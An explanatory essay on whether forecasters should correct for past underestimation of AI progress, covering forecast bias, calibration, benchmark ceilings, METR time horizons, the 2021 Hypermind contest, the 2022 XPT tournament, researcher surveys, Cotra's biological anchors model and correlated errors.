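# Whether forecasters should now adjust for past underestimation of AI progress

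## What does it mean to adjust a forecast for past errors?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters estimate, usually with probabilities, what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first do a particular thing. Since about 2016, researchers and forecasting organisations have gathered enough of these estimates to compare them with what happened. In many of these comparisons, AI got better at tests of language, mathematics and programming sooner than forecasters expected. People disagree about whether forecasters should now shift their estimates toward faster progress and, if so, by how much and on which questions.

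In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting contests, usually on geopolitical and economic questions) had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists in the field had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

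The obvious response to past underestimation is to add something to the next forecast. How much to add, and to whose forecast, depends on a few statistical ideas that are individually simple but easy to confuse with one another.

### Error, bias, noise and calibration

Take five invented forecasts of AI scores on five different tests, each marked out of 100.

| Test | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
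|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| B | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| C | 30 | 52 | +22 |
| D | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| E | 50 | 45 | −5 |

The signed error is positive when AI progressed faster than predicted. It is usually the outcome minus the forecast, but for dates it is the forecast minus the outcome, because faster progress means an earlier date. For example, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class (a handful of famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward) until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems that its AI had found, so the signed error is about +28 years.

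The five errors in the table average +7 points, which chance could easily have produced. Bias means an average signed error that differs from zero *for reasons other than chance*. The individual errors vary around their average by about 11 points (their standard deviation), and this variation is noise. With five independent results and that much noise, chance alone typically moves the average about 5 points from its true value. So +7 hints at a tendency to underestimate, but it is also compatible with no such tendency.

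The distinction matters because a forecaster can remove a bias by adding a constant, while adding a constant does nothing about noise. Suppose someone had added 7 points to all five forecasts. A and C improve a lot. D improves a little, while B and E, which were already slightly too high, get worse. The average miss, ignoring sign, falls from 9.8 points only to 9.2, and that is on the very forecasts that supplied the correction. (An adjustment so large that it creates an error in the opposite direction is an overcorrection. D shows one on a small scale, since its error goes from +5 to −2.)

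Calibration, which is separate from bias, is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About a fifth of the events a forecaster calls 20% likely should happen. A forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance should expect roughly one in 43 of them to happen, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that anybody was badly calibrated. The same test works for ranges. If each forecast in the table had carried an 80% range of ten points either side, the ranges should have contained four outcomes in five, but they would have contained three. A forecaster who is right on average has no bias, but can still be badly calibrated by being much too sure each time.

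### Benchmarks and their ceilings

Much of the record concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that people use to score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 real software problems in Python. OSWorld has 361 simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check.

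A benchmark score can't go above 100%, and the practical ceiling is often lower because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are flawed and that scores level off at around 90%. A forecast of 90% can be at most 10 points too low but as much as 90 points too high, so late, high forecasts will look less biased toward underestimating progress than early, low ones, even if the forecasters think in the same way.

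Scores also tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, so a one-point gain is a bigger step at either end than in the middle. Todd reports having missed that, on the kind of curve benchmark scores had been following, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. In 2025 Todd forecast that the FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

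RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, has a different shape. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a baseline that human experts set. An AI can score above 1, though Epoch AI estimates that the theoretical maximum is only about 1.8.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a measure meant to avoid the ceiling. METR times skilled people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a human needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports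 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

People often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works unattended for two hours, since it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

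Time horizons are also a rough measure. In a January 2026 note on their limits, METR (2026) said the error bars were about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. It also estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

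By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they lagged on work that needs judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

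### Moving the centre, widening the range, changing the rate

"Adjusting a forecast" can mean at least three things. Suppose a benchmark score is 30% today, and a forecaster expects it to rise 20 points a year. The brackets show the forecaster's 80% range.

| | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 50 (40–60) | 70 (55–85) |
| Centre moved up 10 points | 60 (50–70) | 80 (65–95) |
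| Range doubled | 50 (30–70) | 70 (40–100) |
| Rate raised to 30 points a year | 60 (50–70) | 90 (75–100) |

Moving the centre and changing the rate give identical answers for next year, and they come apart in the second. A forecaster who moves the centre is assuming that forecasts start from the wrong place by some fixed amount. One who changes the rate is assuming that progress itself runs faster than they thought, and that error compounds. (Three years at 30 points a year would put the score at 120%, which is one reason forecasters don't extend straight lines on benchmarks for long.)

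Widening the range makes very low scores more likely as well as very high ones, so it doesn't imply that the original forecast was too low or too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the original forecast gives about a 3% chance that next year's score will pass 65. Doubling the range raises that to about 17% without changing the central estimate, and moving the centre raises it to about 26%. So a run of supposedly unlikely events doesn't by itself show whether the forecasters' central estimates were too low or their ranges too narrow.

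Real revisions tend to mix these kinds of adjustment. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. Cotra predicted 24 hours because recent doublings might have been faster, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40. A month later a new model reached around 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by year's end, well above the original range.

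The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting advanced AI early, changed the rate explicitly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowers Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5. These small changes compound. Starting from five hours, a 5.5-month doubling time gives about 23 hours after one year and 103 after two, while a 4-month doubling time gives 40 and 320.

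### What people forecast

Besides benchmark scores, forecasters predict yes-or-no milestones (whether an AI will do something by a given date), arrival dates, and economic effects such as revenue, employment or growth. The fullest forecast of an arrival date is a timeline, which is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a defined capability.

The same people can forecast one kind of outcome well and another badly. Epoch AI's article examines a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure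 was $30.4 billion. They expected about 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. A single upward correction to all these forecasts would have made the ones for FrontierMath and public concern less accurate.

Nobody can build up a track record of predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) will arrive, because it will arrive once, if at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends checking forecasters on nearer-term questions and using the results to weight their longer-range forecasts. This makes the substantial assumption that a correction based on one kind of question also applies to another. The target is also vague. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere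 mentions at least five different working definitions of human-level AGI.

### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-range questions, where expecting little change is usually wise. Sempere suspects that this habit leads to poor forecasts about AI. Not all skilled forecasters share it, though. Sempere's own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects much more from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

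Researchers who answer surveys know the technology but have no particular training in prediction, and their record is uneven. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey of 352 experts and counts only one outcome that fell outside their 90% ranges. In that case AI was late, because it had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. The essay's assessment of a second survey, in 2022, is much less favorable.

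Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who wants to submit them. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, checked Metaculus's AI questions in 2023 and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect advanced AI soon, overestimated the pace of progress in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, so its signed error was negative. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group was then surprised in the other direction. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the expected date for an AI that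 could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of that speed-up had been less than 4%.

Finally, company leaders were a little too optimistic over the 18 months that Todd scored. When they promised something within six months, a forecaster who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

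These groups' forecasts are far apart. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a large panel, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of all the variation in the forecasts, and that the great majority of forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. Suppose a superforecaster expects a score of 30 next year, a researcher 50 and a chief executive 80, and the result is 60. The signed errors are +30, +10 and −20. They average about +7, the same as in the table of five tests, but adding 7 to each forecast would leave the superforecaster far too low and push the executive further off. Forecasters have no single bias to correct, so a correction has to be specific to a particular group answering a particular kind of question.

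### The main positions

Some people would adjust upward because past forecasts have been too low often enough that the next one should start higher. Others would adjust only in some domains. Epoch AI's results point this way, since benchmark forecasts were mostly close and revenue forecasts were far too low. Some would only widen the range, because they take the surprises as evidence of overconfidence and don't trust the direction of past errors to hold. Sempere, for one, suspects that forecasters' lists of hypotheses about AI often omit the right one. Others would leave current forecasts alone, either because they think forecasters have already learned from past errors, as Todd reports having done by the end of 2025, or because they think the prominent forecasts now predict progress that is too fast. Naam (2026) argues the latter in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data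 on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

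## Did forecasts of AI progress err in one direction?

The case for adjusting upward depends mostly on forecasts from 2016 to 2022, which are old enough to check. They come from a forecasting contest that began in 2021, a 2022 tournament, surveys of AI researchers, and a model Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Most of the errors are underestimates, though the surveys support that conclusion much less than the other sources do.

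### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems without answer options. MMLU contains multiple-choice exams, from high-school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition (Something Something v2) and classification of images altered to fool the classifier (adversarial CIFAR-10).

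Between 60 and 70 people each gave a probability distribution and competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The table compares their combined forecasts for the first year with the results, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
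| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Across the four forecasts, AI scored an average of about 12 points higher than predicted, but only 3 points higher when MATH is excluded. On the altered images, it did worse than forecasters expected.

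The MATH error was also partly due to luck. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high. The error of +37.6 points is therefore a poor measure of the forecasters' bias.

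An unlucky closing date can't explain the forecasters' errors, because their forecasts for later years were also too low. In 2021 they expected a MATH score of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The score in June 2023 was 69.6%, about 49 points above the forecast. A Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, resolved at 94.8%, so the 2025 forecast was too low by about 43 points or more.

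Low effort may have contributed to the Hypermind forecasters' errors, since the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, and so may Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some distributions could be. But the forecasting group Samotsvety also underestimated progress on MATH, in a separate forecast that had no such limit and for which Steinhardt paid about $2,500. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did. When Steinhardt's research group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

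### What changed in the second year

Forecasters could enter new predictions for June 2023 until mid-August 2022, by which time Minerva's result was public. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared these predictions with the outcomes. On MATH, the result of 69.6% fell within Hypermind's range. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4%, far outside the predicted distribution. That was about 14 points above Hypermind's July 2022 median of 72.5%, a larger error than the previous year's.

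Steinhardt had publicly called the 72.5% forecast too low at the time, because combining the methods of two existing systems would already have given about 74%. The forecasters seem to have learned from Minerva that MATH scores could jump, but not the more general lesson that their forecasts of language-model progress were too low.

Other forecasters did better on the same two questions. In forecasts published in July 2022, Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution, and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, where the result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did marginally better still. Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each might add. For MATH, a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 18. The list left out that newer models would train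 on more data, but several of the items on it did happen.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the scores depended on the rules for which results counted. Under the rules described in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, a result counted if a lab reported it in a paper or official announcement, even if the lab never released the model. Results from models trained on the test questions didn't count. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but that result didn't count because the method's training had used disallowed data. If it had counted, Steinhardt's slight overestimate on MATH would probably have become an underestimate.

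Some later accounts say that machine-learning researchers forecast better in the second year than in the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for instance, concludes that they had become better calibrated while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence for the researchers' improvement is weak, because Steinhardt's low opinion of them in the first year came from informal hallway conversations, whereas in the second year they submitted numerical forecasts with some incentive to be right. Steinhardt suspects that some of the difference arose because the researchers put in more effort and because experts who bother to register forecasts are more likely to be correct.

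### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was larger and more careful. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to make forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. The tournament rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved others' forecasts. Participants made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

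By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the outcomes on four AI questions. (QuALITY is a reading-comprehension test with long passages.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|
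| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Institute's summary doesn't define these percentages, but they presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. According to Steinhardt, the domain experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. The Metaculus question put the record at the end of that year at 94.8%, which implies that the experts gave the result a chance of around 5%, not the 21.4% in the table. The Institute might have averaged the experts' individual probabilities, which can give a much higher figure than the group's median percentiles do, or it might have used a different final score. Because of this discrepancy, the table is a better guide to the direction of the misses than to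 their exact size.

This comparison treats each percentage as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one or, for the Olympiad, of a result at least as early. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should average 50% over many questions, because outcomes should land in the upper and lower halves of the forecast distributions equally often. If the four questions were independent, such a forecaster would get an average as low as the superforecasters' about once in 1,000 tries, and one as low as the domain experts' about once in 25.

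Those odds exaggerate the evidence, since progress in language models affected all four questions. The Olympiad result is also weaker evidence because the question could be scored only once AI won gold. If progress had been slower than expected, the question would still have been open in 2025. Without the Olympiad, the odds become about one in 120 for the superforecasters and one in eight for the experts. Chance could plausibly explain the experts' misses on the three benchmarks, but the superforecasters' misses remain hard to put down to chance. The expert group was also very small on some AI questions. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports between five and nine AI specialists on the questions about advanced AI.

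In the tournament's first stage, the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, though Minerva had just scored 50%. They later raised their forecasts a great deal, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress." The group still gave the eventual MATH score only a 9.3% chance. This is some evidence that forecasters who know about a past underestimate can adjust for it too little.

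A participant later recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype of the kind that had disappointed before. Participants in the same tournament expected too much progress in climate technology, so the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their caution about AI extended beyond test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was already wrong at publication. The highest cost to date can only rise, so the forecast must have been too low.

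### Surveys of researchers

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061. Hadshar lists two other surveys from the late 2010s, with somewhat different questions and medians of 2060 and 2068. AI Impacts repeated its survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results.

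Nobody can score these dates yet. If a later survey gives an earlier median, either researchers have changed their minds or different researchers answered, and the new date could be as wrong as the old one.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that it would arrive by 2070, when it was defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. Someone who overlooked the difference in definitions could easily mistake the gap for a change of opinion about the speed of progress.

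The surveys also covered narrower milestones, where the forecasts can be checked. The 2016 survey's 90% ranges failed only on Angry Birds, where AI took longer than the range allowed. This gives little support to the idea that experts were already underestimating AI progress in general. But the ranges were wide, so this result doesn't show that the researchers' central estimates were right. The 2022 survey also did worse than the 2016 one.

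### The biological anchors model

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used a different method. It estimated when AI developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has three main steps.

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take. Cotra used several biological comparisons, such as the computation done by a human brain, or by all animal brains over the course of evolution, and gave each a weight.
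2. Estimate how fast "effective compute" grows. This is the computation a developer can buy for its largest training run, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use that computation.
3. Work out when the effective compute available will reach the amount required.

The result was a median date of about 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's model with later data, drawing on a 2025 analysis by John Crox that used Epoch AI's figures. Cotra was roughly right about how fast spending on AI would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall. The central premise that more computation would produce more capable AI has also held up. The model did not account for companies training their AI systems for longer, which was a smaller error.

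Cotra's largest error was assuming that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and algorithms account for roughly three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that transformative AI needs a trillion times more effective compute than developers had in 2020. (The real model used a distribution of requirements, and its growth rates changed over time.) Closing that gap would take about 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold.

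Cotra based the 30% mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow image benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress on transformative AI directly. An improvement of 30% a year means a halving time of about 32 months. The later estimate of 200% means less than 8 months, so Cotra started from a halving time that was already too long and made it longer.

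Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the gains. Matching AlexNet was an easy problem by then. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of her model.

Crox also put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's extended version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median date from 2043 to 2030. The new date is still a forecast, so nobody can yet say that Cotra's 2050 was 20 years too late, but the data do show that an important input was far too low. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that the model was also overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single values. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early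 as today's typical forecast.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were even more conservative. When the Forecasting Research Institute put their forecasts for hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI was around 2090.

### The argument from a shared direction

The basic argument for adjusting upward is that different people, using different methods, all expected too little progress on the quantities that mattered most. Hypermind's forecasters competed for money on benchmark questions, the superforecasters in the tournament spent months arguing with specialists, and Cotra built a quantitative model from trends in computing. If their errors had been unrelated, some would probably have been too high and others too low. That they were all too low suggests the forecasters shared an assumption or habit that made AI progress look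 slower than it was. Unless forecasters have since dropped it, their next forecasts will be too low as well, and it makes sense to raise them even without knowing exactly what the assumption or habit is.

Four independent forecasters with no bias would all underestimate progress one time in 16, so the shared direction is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence comes from the size of the errors, such as a MATH forecast for 2023 that was 49 points too low, and from the superforecasters' failure to adjust enough after a clear warning. Steinhardt's second-year forecasts are the best evidence on the other side, because they show that a well-informed person could come close as early as 2022 without any blanket correction.

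The argument also covers only part of AI progress. The large misses on test scores were all on language and mathematics tests with answers that are easy to mark. The Hypermind forecast was nearly right on video recognition and too high on altered images. None of these results measure progress in robotics or how quickly businesses adopt AI. Open Philanthropy mentions a 2021 analysis of a broader set of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress.

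Most of the scored forecasts also looked only one to four years ahead, and all of them date from before ChatGPT. The median forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI examined were mostly much closer to the actual results. The tournament's longer-range questions are still open, including whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

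## How many separate surprises does the record contain?

The chance that four unbiased forecasts would all underestimate progress is one in 16 only if their errors are independent. In this record, some people contributed to more than one forecast. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (2022), Eli Lifland describes competing in the Hypermind contest and belonging to Samotsvety, which made the separate MATH forecast. A commenter under *AI forecasting two years in* took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament. Other tournament participants read the Hypermind results before finalizing their own forecasts.

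The outcomes also overlapped. In June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of it trained further on mathematics held the record on MATH. Anyone who hadn't expected such a good model was likely to forecast too low on both. Lifland attributes the 2022 misses on these two benchmarks partly to a single mistake, underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, drew attention to the field.

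Assumptions about money could have the same effect. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* calculates that the tournament's superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by roughly 6 to 11% a year, compared with 34 to 91% in a model that Epoch AI had built from past trends. The two ranges cover different periods and confidence levels, so the comparison is rough. One team thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million, and another wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. Forecasters who expected spending to grow slowly had a reason to expect lower scores on every benchmark.

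### Counting correlated errors

Suppose AI beats the forecasts on ten benchmarks. The effective number of observations is the number of independent results that would carry as much information about the forecasters' average error as these ten do:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. ρ is 0 if one error doesn't help predict another and 1 if they always move together. The formula assumes that all the errors vary by the same amount and that every pair has the same correlation. With ρ at 0.5, the errors on the ten benchmarks count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent errors.

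The last column of the table gives the typical distance between the average of ten errors and the true bias. It uses the 11 points of noise from the invented forecasts at the start.

| ρ | Effective number of observations | Typical chance error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 8.2 points |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10.5 points |

An average error of +7 points would be fairly good evidence of bias in the first row and very little in the other two. More benchmarks of the same kind barely help, because at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand of them provide slightly less evidence than two independent results.

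Nobody has measured ρ for AI forecasts, and one year's results aren't enough to estimate it, because a shock that raises every score by the same amount can't be distinguished from a bias. The correlation between benchmark scores is a rough guide. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the figure is nearly as high across subjects (0.68) as within them (0.79). If ρ is 0.73, ten benchmarks provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

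That is probably too pessimistic. Scores correlate partly because newer and larger models do better at nearly everything. Forecasters already expect this, and only the unexpected part of a score goes into the error. Estimates of how much the benchmarks have in common also vary. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 language models to a single factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a different set of benchmarks, the largest component accounts for about half. A second, weaker component separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models cluster at one end of it, apparently because Anthropic concentrated on coding. So a surprise in coding doesn't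 have to come with one in mathematics, even if it often does.

Correlation between errors lowers the effective number of surprises. This removes the extra confidence that seems to come from finding the same error ten times, but it doesn't make a large error smaller.

### Four unlikely outcomes in one tournament

The 2022 tournament shows how much this can matter. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities for them (9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%) would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. (That is much longer odds than the one in 1,000 given earlier for a low average, because it requires all four results to be at least as good as they were.)

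Now suppose the outcomes were as dependent as possible, so that in every possible future where AI won Olympiad gold by July 2025, it also reached the other three scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, 2.3%. It can't be higher, because all four can't happen more often than the least likely one. By the same reasoning, the domain experts' forecasts imply a chance of at most 8.6%, which is what they gave the medal.

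| How the four outcomes are related | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Correlation of 0.7 between each pair | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 19 |
| As dependent as possible | 1 in 43 (2.3%) | 1 in 12 (8.6%) |

The middle row assumes bell-curve distributions, and its correlation is a guess based on benchmark scores. The bottom row is unlikely to be correct. A system that can win Olympiad gold can presumably do the easier problems in MATH, but in 2022 one could imagine a specialised theorem-proving program that won the medal and did badly on QuALITY's long passages.

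This gap affects how strongly the results suggest bias. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the superforecasters were biased toward slow progress. Suppose also that the four outcomes had a 30% chance of all happening if the superforecasters were biased, and that the table gives the right odds if they weren't. After seeing the results, this person should be more than 99.9% sure of the bias if the outcomes were independent, and about 77% sure if they were as dependent as possible. Under the same assumptions, the figures for the domain experts are 97% and 47%. (The 20% and the 30% are invented, but other reasonable values give a similar contrast.) So even with the greatest possible dependence, the superforecasters' record counts against them, though the experts' record then leaves the question open.

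It's also possible that no single person held all four of the group's probabilities. Groups usually combine forecasts one question at a time, often by taking the median. Suppose three people forecast two events. One gives them 50% and 2%, the second gives them 2% and 50%, and the third gives both 5%. The group's median is 5% for each event, and multiplying the medians gives a 0.25% chance of both. But if each person treats the events as independent, the first two put the chance of both at 1%, so the group's median for both would be 1%, four times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a probability for each outcome but not for the combination, so the 1 in 32,000 isn't anybody's forecast. The ceiling of 2.3% is safer, because each person's probability for all four outcomes must be no higher than their probability for the medal. The same limit applies to the group's figure whether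 the Institute used medians or averages, provided the same people answered all four questions.

People who got these questions right also deserve less credit because the questions were not independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. They could guess the winner of the 2024 presidential election and base every other answer on that guess. Half the time, they would look brilliant on dozens of questions because they had guessed one correctly. Similarly, someone who bet in 2021 that larger language models would keep getting better could have got many AI questions right from that one guess.

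### Which questions get counted

Forecasting questions aren't a random sample of everything AI might do. Platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, and Epoch AI's researchers suspect that a benchmark gets more attention when the top models do badly on it. Scores on such a benchmark have plenty of room to rise, and developers have a reason to work on it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication, according to a commenter on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

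This makes the forecasters' errors a poor guide to tasks that developers aren't competing to solve. It doesn't excuse the errors, because the forecasters knew which benchmarks they were predicting and could have looked up what happened to earlier ones. Lifland admits to not having done this enough.

People also tend to remember the misses more than the forecasts that were nearly right, such as one that was off by two points on video recognition. Steinhardt's contest had four benchmarks, and AI did worse than expected on the one with altered images, but his second-year review scored only MATH and MMLU, the two most notable. One reader of the first-year results wrote that they had caused more worry about AI risk than any other post on the forum that year, "Perhaps for no particularly good reason."

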